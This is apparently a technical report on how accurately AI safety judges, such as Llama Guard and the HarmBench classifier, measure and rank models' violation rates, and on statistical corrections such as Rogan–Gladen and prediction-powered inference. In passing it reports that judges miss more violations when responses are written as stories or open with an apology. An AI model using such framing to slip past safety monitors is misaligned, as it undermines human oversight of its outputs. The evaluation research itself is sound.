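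| Judge | Violations missed, original | Violations missed, as stories | FPR, original | FPR, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Two hypothetical models each break the rule in 20% of their responses, but one writes in the original style and the other tells stories. With these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would measure a violation rate of 35% for the first model and 24% for the second, while Llama Guard 3 would measure 29% and 34%. The judges would rank the models in opposite orders even though neither model is safer.

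Each error rate comes from only 50 responses, so a change of a few points could be chance. The 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate is unlikely to be chance. But real models differ in style less neatly than this, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be between two ordinary chatbots.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied how wording affects pairwise judging, where a judge decides which of two responses is safer. They gave 11 judges pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, so the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology, and most of the other judges also tended to choose it. Command R strongly favored the version without it.

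The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Making responses longer without adding information moved win rates by two points at most, so verbosity seems to matter much less than apology in safety judging. (When the two responses were otherwise identical, several judges did prefer the shorter one.)

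Agreement with human labels did not predict which judges would resist these effects. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, at 71%, but strongly favoured apologies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest, at 62%, and was almost unaffected by them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that most safe responses in an ordinary test set may contain an apology. A judge that has only learned to look for apologies would then agree with people most of the time.

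Pairwise results suggest that a judge may miss more violations from a model that apologises before complying, which would make that model look safer. However, these results don't give us a TPR or an FPR.

### Labels for flagged responses only

The lowest accuracies come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and tested four judges, again including the HarmBench classifier, on responses from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

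Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. If both sets of responses were evenly split between violations and non-violations, these accuracies would correspond to a $J$ of −0.10 and 0.16.

These figures are not error rates on all responses. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues first ran a different judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the responses it flagged. This removed the plain refusals that almost any judge would label correctly. According to the published counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision was only about 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages the other way round, but its statement that higher harm scores were rarer fits the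 counts.)

An invented example shows how much this selection can affect $J$. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and 220 of the 1,000 are real violations. A second judge flags 60% of those violations and 50% of the 780 harmless responses, so its $J$ on these 1,000 labelled responses is 0.10. If StrongREJECT missed no violations and the second judge passes the other 9,000 responses, the second judge's FPR on the full set is 4% and its $J$ is 0.56. In practice StrongREJECT probably missed some violations, and no one can tell from the labels whether the other judges would have caught them.

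The study is better evidence about whether a second judge can check the first one's flags. The second judge mostly couldn't, and the judges tended to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not fix. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but only between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges had mislabelled.

False alarms also changed the ranking of attacks. On Gemma-3-1B, the Best-of-N attack had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. Best-of-N can generate up to 10,000 responses to a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so a single false alarm is enough. With an FPR of 0.1% and independent errors, 1,000 harmless responses would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

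Gao also recommends multiplying the measured violation rate by precision, but notes that this can't correct for a low TPR. For Qwen2.5-7B, it would lower the measured rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, even though the true rate was 45.3%. The corrected ranking of attacks could therefore still be wrong if the judge misses more violations under some attacks than others.

### Error rates for each model judged

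*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether leading models would help with weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses, and they report its error rates separately for each model.

The evaluator flagged 4.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmless responses and less than 3% of every other model's. It missed 24.7% of Gemini's violations, 23.0% of Grok 4.3's, and a smaller share of every other model's. Its miss rate varied more between subjects than between models. It missed 33% of violations in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so if two models had the same number of violations, one whose violations were mostly in biology would look safer than one whose violations were mostly in cybersecurity.

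Timm and colleagues conclude that these errors don't affect their comparison of models. This is reasonable for their main result, because the most effective set of attacks found hundreds of widely successful jailbreaks for two models and none for two others. The conclusion would not be safe for models with similar violation rates. The FPR on Gemini was at least 1.6 points higher than on any other model, a difference that could reverse the order of two models whose true rates differ by one point.

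*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a judge ensemble to evaluate eight open-weight models. In a human-labelled sample, the ensemble missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations, which gives a $J$ of about 0.46.

These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge with a positive $J$ should measure a violation rate at least as high as its FPR, but the benchmark's average rates were 11.08% on ordinary prompts and 18.65% under attack. Unless MLCommons adjusted the published rates, the human-labelled sample must have contained harder cases than the benchmark. Maple and colleagues consider the ensemble adequate for grading models relative to one another, but that depends on its error rates being similar across the eight models. Three of the models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues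 list the evaluator's behaviour as a possible reason.

Evidence of unequal error rates also comes from outside safety. Li compared judges' verdicts on coding agents with the results of software tests. All three judges in the main analysis had error rates that depended on the agent, even after allowing for the task and for whether the agent had succeeded. This produced a detectable bias in 32 of 60 comparisons between two versions of an agent. The judges also accepted more failed work from more capable agents. If more capable models' safety violations are also harder to recognise, rankings will make those models look safer than they are, but coding results can't establish whether those violations are harder to recognise.

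### Judges and their own model family

Developers often use one of their own models as a judge, or a model from a company whose other models are being ranked. If a judge were more lenient toward models from its own family, it would have a lower TPR or FPR on those models.

This bias is clear in some judgements of quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found more mixed results when judges checked answers against specific criteria. Most judges gave too much credit to models from their own family, and GPT-5 did so heavily on a coding benchmark. However, two Llama models were harder on their own family on a health benchmark.

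Recent studies of safety labels have not found a strong bias of this kind:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that individual judges assigned to each model. Judges did not consistently assign lower rates to their own families.
- In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges at first seemed to favour their own families. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error in each case.
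- *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared harm labels from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on simulated counselling. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's responses and 62% of Gemini 2.5's.

The third result is weak evidence, because an agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient. The other two are more informative, but an effect too small to notice in either could still change the ranking of models whose violation rates differ by half a point.

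Hiding the source of each response from the judge is an easy precaution against self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

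### The limits of human labels

Some audits define their error rates differently from TPR and FPR. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and concludes that its judge is rarely too strict. Both figures are shares of all 270 responses checked. The reported precision implies that only about 75 were harmless, so the judge's FPR was about 13%.

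How researchers choose responses for labelling can also distort the rates. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) took 100 responses that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged and 100 that it had passed. People found one false alarm in the first group and 13 missed violations in the second. In this sample the judge caught 99 of 112 violations, a TPR of 88%. But if it flagged only 10% of all responses, its overall TPR would be about 46%, because the sample would underrepresent passed responses, which contain all the missed violations.

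The same study argues that these misses make its results conservative, because they shrink the gap between a more harmful model and a less harmful one. This is true if the judge misses the same share of violations from both models, but the 13 misses are too few to check that well.

Human labels also contain mistakes. When two annotators labelled 200 responses for *Jev-as-a-Reward*, they disagreed on 29. Timm and colleagues had second annotators label a fifth of their sample and reported a high Cohen's kappa of 0.80. A blind relabelling still overturned some of the original labels. Annotators can also make the same mistakes as judges. In a separate check by Gao, one annotator misjudged two harmful responses because they opened with a refusal, which also misled the prompted judges.

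Labels can also differ because studies define harm differently. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful goal. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. Under the MLCommons standard, a response that gives only background information and doesn't endorse the behaviour is not a violation. A judge that follows one of these last two rules perfectly could still have a high error rate against labels based on the other.

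The prompts may not suit the definition either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from one jailbreaking study and found only one where complying would clearly have broken the relevant company policy. Rewriting the judge's instructions to match the intended rule may not be enough to make the judge apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned.

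Showing that a judge is equally good on every model takes far more labels than showing that it is poor on a particular set of responses under a particular rule. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model, and the number of labels needed may be why. If the FPR is about 5%, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes roughly 420 labelled harmless responses from each. Detecting a ten-point difference in TPR takes about 130 violations from each, which means labelling more than 4,000 randomly chosen responses per model if the violation rate is 3%. Timm and colleagues' 600 labels, divided among several models, are too few to detect a three-point FPR difference.

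## The same responses scored by different judges

Researchers can compare judges without human labels by having several of them score the same stored responses. Because the responses are identical, any change in the ranking must come from the judges. But without trusted labels, researchers can't tell which ranking is right. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges put 1,602 runs of AI agents on scientific tasks in nearly the same order, though they disagreed about how good the runs were. The order is reproducible, but it could still be wrong if the judges share a bias.

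### Twelve versions of one judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every response 12 times, using a different version of its instructions each time. Some versions told it to check the response claim by claim and others to assess it as a whole, and half of them gave it an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

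DeepSeek V3's measured violation rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate varied the least, by 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from minor rewording. DeepSeek's rate was 20.3% with the system prompt "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

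The table gives the measured rates under three of the 12 versions. Version A had the lowest average rate of the 12, and version C had the highest.

| Model | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 29.0% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
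| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 5.7% | 12.9% | 17.6% |

GLM-5 had a higher violation rate than Sonnet under version A but a lower one under version B. The mean Kendall's tau across all pairs of versions was 0.89, so two versions disagreed, on average, about the order of slightly less than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek always had the highest rate, and MiniMax always had the lowest or tied for it.

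Zhang also drew 1,000 random resamples of the 400 requests and counted how often a pair of models changed order between at least two of the 12 versions. These percentages are much higher than the number of reversals in the published rates:

| Pair of models | Resamples with a reversal | Versions that reverse the usual order | Versions with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet | 83.6% | 2 of 12 | 1 |
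| Kimi and Sonnet | 67.9% | 1 of 12 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi | 55.8% | 0 of 12 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax | 51.5% | 0 of 12 | 1 |

A resample counts as a reversal even if 11 versions agree and only one differs. The 83.6% therefore means that an evaluator with 12 wordings to choose from could probably find one that puts GLM-5 ahead and another that puts Sonnet ahead, not that a new wording would probably reverse their order.

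### Strictness and order

Versions A and C rank the six models identically, even though the average violation rate is three times as high under version C. A judge can therefore flag many more responses without changing the ranking. We would expect this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

But equal error rates would also multiply every gap between models by the same number, apart from chance. From version A to version C, DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5 grew from 5.0 to 14.5 points and Kimi's lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 0.7 to 12.3, but GLM-5's lead over Sonnet shrank from 3.5 to 1.2. Chance could explain some of this, since a gap of 0.7 points amounts to only about three responses.

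When $J$ is positive, a model's measured rate is expected to be at least the judge's FPR, so MiniMax's measured rate under version C suggests that the FPR on its responses is probably close to 0.5% or lower. If the FPR were equally low on every model, almost all of DeepSeek's flags under version C would be real violations, and version A would be missing nearly two thirds of them. Alternatively, version C may wrongly flag many more of DeepSeek's responses than MiniMax's. That would make sense if MiniMax mostly gave plain refusals, which almost any judge would pass.

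Much of the disagreement between versions concerned copyright. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, and their measured violation rate varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 versions, enough to move the overall rate by about ten points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. This breakdown is approximate, because the published category rates imply a lower overall average (9.4%) than the published model rates do (12.2%). Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether many of these responses are harmful, such as when a model paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition of harm also fits copyright poorly, since a song lyric is not actionable information.

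A stricter version of the judge would greatly raise the measured violation rate of a model that often paraphrases protected texts but hardly change the rate of a model that refuses, even if the judge applied the same standard to both.

Whether strictness matters depends on what the evaluators want to know. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) points out that a judge can keep models in the right order while downgrading critical failures to "low" or "pass". One small judge in that study downgraded 44% of the cases that the largest judge had rated critical or high. An organisation that has to find and fix individual failures could not rely on such a judge, even if it ranked the models correctly.

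### Changing the judge as well as the wording

In a second experiment, Zhang split the 12 versions among three judge models, with Sonnet, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5 using four each. The mean Kendall's tau fell to 0.74, which means about two pairs in 15 changed order between rankings. Because no two judge models used the same version, this experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording.

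Given the same instructions, Sonnet was the strictest of the three judges. With the four versions of the instructions that GLM-5 used, Sonnet flagged 17.0% of responses and GLM-5 flagged 14.2%. With the versions that MiniMax used, Sonnet flagged 11.6% and MiniMax flagged 8.6%. Sonnet's average rate of 7.9% makes it look more lenient than GLM-5, but GLM-5's four versions were also the ones that produced the highest rates in the first experiment.

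Khan and Hadfield-Menell avoided this problem at the level of whole scoring methods. They took five safety benchmarks, separated each into its prompts and its scorer, and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. A scorer here includes the judge model, its instructions, its rating scale and the cutoff for "unsafe". They generated each response once and gave it to all five scorers. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share of responses flagged was:

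| Scorer | Share flagged | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97.4% | Any level of answer |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal |
| HarmEval | about 35% | Anything that raises an ethical concern |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% | Serious violation of a usage policy |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% | Specific harmful details |

For a typical model, changing the scorer affected the measured rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The comparison also concerns the level of the rates rather than the ranking. A scorer that doubled every model's rate would increase the standard deviation across scorers without changing the ranking.

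They ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two models that their makers had modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Positions in the middle of the ranking varied much more. A model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine positions, and two others, one medical and one financial, spanned six. These ranges reflect changes in prompts as well as scorers, so changing only the judge may have moved the models less.

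The three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a specialist domain. This might mean that scorers have different error rates on such models, perhaps because the models write in an unusual style. But most of the middle-ranked models were domain fine-tunes, so the instability could instead come from their similar violation rates.

A judge that flags nearly every response can barely distinguish between models. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, for example, flagged 97.4% of responses overall. If 30% of the responses were real violations and the scorer flagged all of them, it would still have to flag about 96% of the harmless responses to reach that rate. Its $J$ could then be at most 0.037, which would shrink a true gap of 20 points between two models to 0.7 points. To rank models with similar rates as reliably as a perfect judge, it would need at least 87 times as many responses.

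Such a scorer also looks very consistent because it gives nearly the same rate whatever the prompts, but stable rates are useful only if the scorer still distinguishes between the models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics gave more stable rates across prompt sets, and that JailbreakBench's was the most stable of the four other scorers. Part of that stability may reflect how few responses JailbreakBench's scorer flags.

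### When a change of level comes with a change of order

In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on two sets of Korean safety prompts that combine text and images, one covering general risks and the other covering risks specific to Korean culture. They used two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, and normally counted a response as unsafe if either flagged it. They then ranked the models again using three other rules.

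| Rule for counting a violation | Average rate, general | Tau with the usual ranking | Average rate, cultural | Tau with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge flags it (usual rule) | 37.9% | – | 30.9% | – |
| GPT-5 nano flags it | 33.1% | 0.94 | 21.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B flags it | 24.0% | 0.52 | 23.3% | 0.85 |
| Both judges flag it | 19.2% | 0.52 | 13.8% | 0.85 |

All four rules identified the same most and least vulnerable models, but the order of the models between them changed. A tau of 0.52 means that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects the level of the rates but not the order of the models is therefore true only of the extremes.

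Requiring both judges to agree cut the average violation rate roughly in half on both sets of prompts, but it reordered about 16 pairs of models on the general prompts and only about five on the cultural ones. So we can't predict how much the ranking will change from the drop in the average rate. These figures may also understate how much the two judges disagree, because the usual rule already counts flags from both.

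### Judges that rank themselves

In Zhang's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six models. It was also in both pairs that changed order most often. The experiment had no human labels and no second judge using the same instructions, so it can't rule out that Sonnet looked safer than it was because it was lenient towards its own responses.

Kim and colleagues checked for this problem. Three of their 12 models came from the same family as one of the judges. When they scored each of these models using only the unrelated judge, its rank changed by at most two places. This suggests the effect is limited, but a change of two places would matter near the top of the ranking.

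A judge that is lenient towards its own family may be lenient towards every family. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini's average score across all 3,000 responses was 0.70 points above the average of the other two judges, GPT-5 and Claude. For responses from Gemini's own family, the gap was about one point, with Gemini giving an average of 4.14 and the other two giving 3.16. The paper describes this gap as a premium for Gemini's own family, but much of it is general leniency.

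Claude was more lenient than usual when scoring its own responses, and by a wider margin than Gemini was. Its scores were about 0.64 points below the other judges' across all responses, but only 0.12 points below theirs on its own. This relative leniency is what affects a ranking.

### Random variation in a single judge

Some disagreement between judges is random, since a language model can give different verdicts when it judges the same response more than once. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, studied this in aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time.

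Setting the temperature to zero helped but did not make the judge fully repeatable. Even when Tamba forced the judge to choose the most probable next word at every step, its verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Because the items were borderline, these results don't show how often verdicts would change across a whole benchmark. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, no longer let users set the temperature.

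*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often repeated runs of the same judge disagree. Four judges compared the quality of ten models' answers with a fixed baseline, and each judged every answer ten times at a temperature of zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts, while two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13%.

Most of this variation averaged out in the rankings. Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge averaged 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge, but ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 between different judges. The differences between judges were therefore mostly systematic. Ayyagari warns, however, that a length limit cut off some answers, which the judges may have treated differently.

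If two runs of a safety judge also disagreed on 5% of responses, that disagreement would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for one model's rate on 400 responses, and 1.1 points for the gap between two models. This is far too small to explain DeepSeek's 24-point swing, but large enough to explain why Kimi briefly overtook Sonnet in Zhang's experiment, by 8.9% to 8.3%. It might also explain why GLM-5 and Sonnet changed places under version B, where they were 1.8 points apart.

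Averaging a judge's labels over several runs reduces this run-to-run noise, but not the noise from having too few prompts. Ayyagari estimates that even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard statistically unresolved.

Scoring a fixed set of responses also leaves out how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes complied with and sometimes refused rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Two judges could agree on how models rank based on one set of responses, and a new set could still change the ranking.

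### Chance or unequal error rates

A negative $J$ is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the models at the top and bottom of the rankings stayed in place. The remaining explanations are chance and unequal error rates. Both are most likely to reorder models with similar violation rates, so we can't tell which one caused the instability in the middle of a ranking.

Chance can produce many reversals even when every judge treats all models alike. Suppose two models give 400 responses each, and 12% of one model's responses and 14% of the other's are violations. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 on both models would put them in the wrong order about 15% of the time, because its mistakes happen to fall more heavily on one model. Two such judges with independent mistakes would disagree about the order 25% of the time. Among 12 such judges, at least two would disagree 85%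 of the time.

This is close to the 83.6% that Zhang reports for GLM-5 and Sonnet, but the comparison is rough. The 12 versions all used the same judge model and must have shared many mistakes, which would make chance reversals less common. They also differed greatly in strictness. Still, a high reversal percentage is not enough to show that error rates differ between models.

More prompts would help to distinguish the two explanations. If each judge's error rates are the same for every model, the judges' rankings should all converge on the true order as the number of responses grows. If two judges still disagree about a pair of models by more than chance can explain, at least one of them must have different error rates on the two models (or a $J$ below zero). Running each judge repeatedly on the same responses would show how much of the disagreement comes from random variation in the judges.

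To find out which judge is wrong, evaluators could then have people label responses, starting with those on which the judges disagree. From version A to version B, the share of responses flagged rose by 6.7 percentage points for GLM-5 (about 27 responses) and 12 points for Sonnet (about 48). Labels would show whether Sonnet's additional flags are mostly real violations that version A missed or mostly false alarms from version B. Covering all these disagreements for both models would take at least 75 labels, and probably somewhat more, because some responses may have been flagged only under version A. Reviewers should also label some responses on which the versions agree, since both could be making the same mistake.

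If the error rates do differ, it would help to know whether the type of request explains the difference. Li separates the error in a comparison into a part due to the mix of tasks on which each agent succeeds or fails, and a remainder due to the agent itself. Zhang's data would allow a simple version of this test, which is to remove the copyright requests. If GLM-5 and Sonnet then kept the same order under all 12 versions, the reversals would probably come from disagreement about copyright and not from how the judge treats each model.

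*CESBench* (2026), a benchmark of security engineering for connected devices, had its judge score some responses twice and another judge score the same ones. A person who didn't know which model had written each response also rescored 251 responses from 11 models. The gap between the judge's scores and the person's showed no clear trend from weaker to stronger models. This is some evidence against a general bias towards strong models, but it would not reveal a bias for or against one particular model. With only about 23 responses per model, the comparison could also miss differences of a few points, which are enough to reorder models with close scores.

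## Correcting violation rates before ranking

Evaluators can also use human labels to correct the measured violation rates. They estimate the judge's TPR and FPR on a calibration set of responses with trusted labels, then use those estimates to adjust each model's rate. The effect on the ranking depends on whether they use the same TPR and FPR for every model or estimate them separately for each one.

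### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

A model's expected measured rate is $y = \text{FPR} + J \cdot x$. Solving for the true rate gives

$$x = \frac{y - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for AI judges.

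In an earlier example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 measured three models at 14%, 18% and 26%. Subtracting 10 percentage points and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The third model's rate is again four times the first's, so a scheme that grades by ratio, like AILuminate's, would grade it correctly.

The calibration set doesn't need the same share of violations as the benchmark, because TPR and FPR don't depend on that share. When Lee and colleagues simulated a mismatch, the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased, unlike three alternatives. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found this advantage when comparing the estimator with its own method, which calibrates the judge's scores directly. That method was off by 14 points when the shares differed by 20 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

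The responses used to estimate a judge's error rates need to be about as hard to judge as those in the benchmark. The human-labelled sample for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark was apparently harder. Correcting the benchmark's average violation rate on ordinary prompts with error rates from that sample gives about −59%.

### Why a shared correction keeps the order

If evaluators use one TPR and one FPR for every model, the FPR cancels when they subtract one corrected rate from another:

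$$x_b - x_a = \frac{y_b - y_a}{J}$$

As long as the estimated $J$ is positive, the corrected gap between two models has the same sign as the measured gap, even if the estimates of TPR and FPR are wrong. Applying the same correction to every model can therefore make the violation rates more accurate, but it can't change how the models rank.

Correcting violation rates can create ties between models. The code that Lee and colleagues published sets any corrected rate below zero to zero. With an estimated false positive rate of 5%, models measured at 3.9% and 4.6% would both come out at 0%, and evaluators would lose whatever information the original order contained. They can avoid this by ranking models on the corrected rates without setting negative values to zero.

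*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how easily corrected rates can fall below zero. Its judge checked whether products and films that language models recommended were in a catalogue. Correction changed the rates on the Amazon catalogue but not the order of the catalogues. On the film catalogue, the estimate of specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

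The choice of judge matters as much after a shared correction as before it. Dividing by $J$ increases the gaps between models' rates and the noise in those rates by the same factor, so the chance of putting two models in the wrong order doesn't change. Suppose evaluators collect 1,000 responses from a model that breaks the rule 10% of the time. Even if they know the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and 12.9 percentage points for one with a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.2.

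### How uncertain a corrected rate is

In practice the error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for a corrected rate:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + (1-x)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{neg}}} + x^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{pos}}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses from the model, and $n_{\text{neg}}$ and $n_{\text{pos}}$ are the numbers of harmless and violating responses in the calibration set. The three terms are the uncertainty in the measured rate, in the FPR and in the TPR. The estimator divides by $J$, which multiplies every error by $1/J$ and every variance by $1/J^2$. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports an average $J$ of 0.41 for predicting which of two answers people prefer, but only 0.05 for deciding whether code is correct. At $J = 0.05$, correction makes each error 20 times as large.

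To turn the variance into a 95% confidence interval, Lee and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Add one flagged and one unflagged response to each of the two calibration groups, and about two of each to the benchmark responses. This keeps the interval from being too narrow when counts are small.
2. Recalculate the error rates, the measured rate and the corrected rate from the adjusted counts.
3. Shift the corrected rate slightly to allow for the estimated error rates in the formula.
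4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and cut off the result at 0% and 100%.

For example, if the calibration set is the 1,000 labelled responses in this report's first table and the judge flags 120 of 1,000 responses from a new model, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.70, or 10%, with an interval from 6.6% to 14.2%. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never did.

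Evaluators shouldn't compare two models by checking whether these intervals overlap. Errors in shared TPR and FPR estimates shift both models' rates in the same direction, so the order is more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge is more precise than having people label a random sample of the model's responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The requirement is strict when violations are rare. If the true rate is 3% and the TPR is 90%, their formula requires an FPR of about 2% or lower, even with unlimited judge labels. However, evaluators can reuse a shared calibration set for many models.

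### Separate error rates for each model

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model can change how the models rank. In the earlier reversal, models A and B had true rates of 10% and 6% but measured rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10% and 11.5%, which is still the wrong order. Correcting B with its own FPR of 10% and $J$ of 0.80 gives 6%.

The price is more noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the human votes into calibration and test data. They counted how often the ranking exactly matched the one from human votes:

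| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Applying the same correction to every chatbot could not have improved these rankings, so the gains must come from using separate judge error rates for each chatbot. Correction improved the rankings from the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong, but it made GPT-4.1's usually correct ranking less accurate until the calibration set was larger.

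If the judge's errors depend on something observable, such as response length, evaluators can instead estimate error rates within each group of responses, correct each group's violation rate and average the results. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension. It could help where models differ mainly in their mix of responses, but it won't remove a bias against one model within a group.

### Prediction-powered inference

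Another approach begins with human labels on a random sample of each model's own responses and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI, and later improved it as PPI++. The estimate is

$$\hat{x} = h + \lambda\,(y_U - y_L)$$

where $h$ is the share of violations that people found in the labelled sample, $y_L$ is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and $y_U$ is the share it flags among the unlabelled responses. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge counts. PPI always sets it to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance.

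Suppose a model gives 3,000 responses and reviewers label 300 of them, finding 15 violations (5%). The judge flags 25 of the labeled responses (8.3%), of which 12 are violations and 13 are harmless, but it flags only 7% of the other 2,700. The labeled sample probably has a higher violation rate than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 5%. With the best $\lambda$, about 0.49, the PPI++ estimate is about 4.4%.

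We calculated the standard error of four possible estimates from these figures:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.26 points |
| PPI++ | 1.00 points |
| PPI | 1.28 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, using the same 300 labels | 1.82 points |

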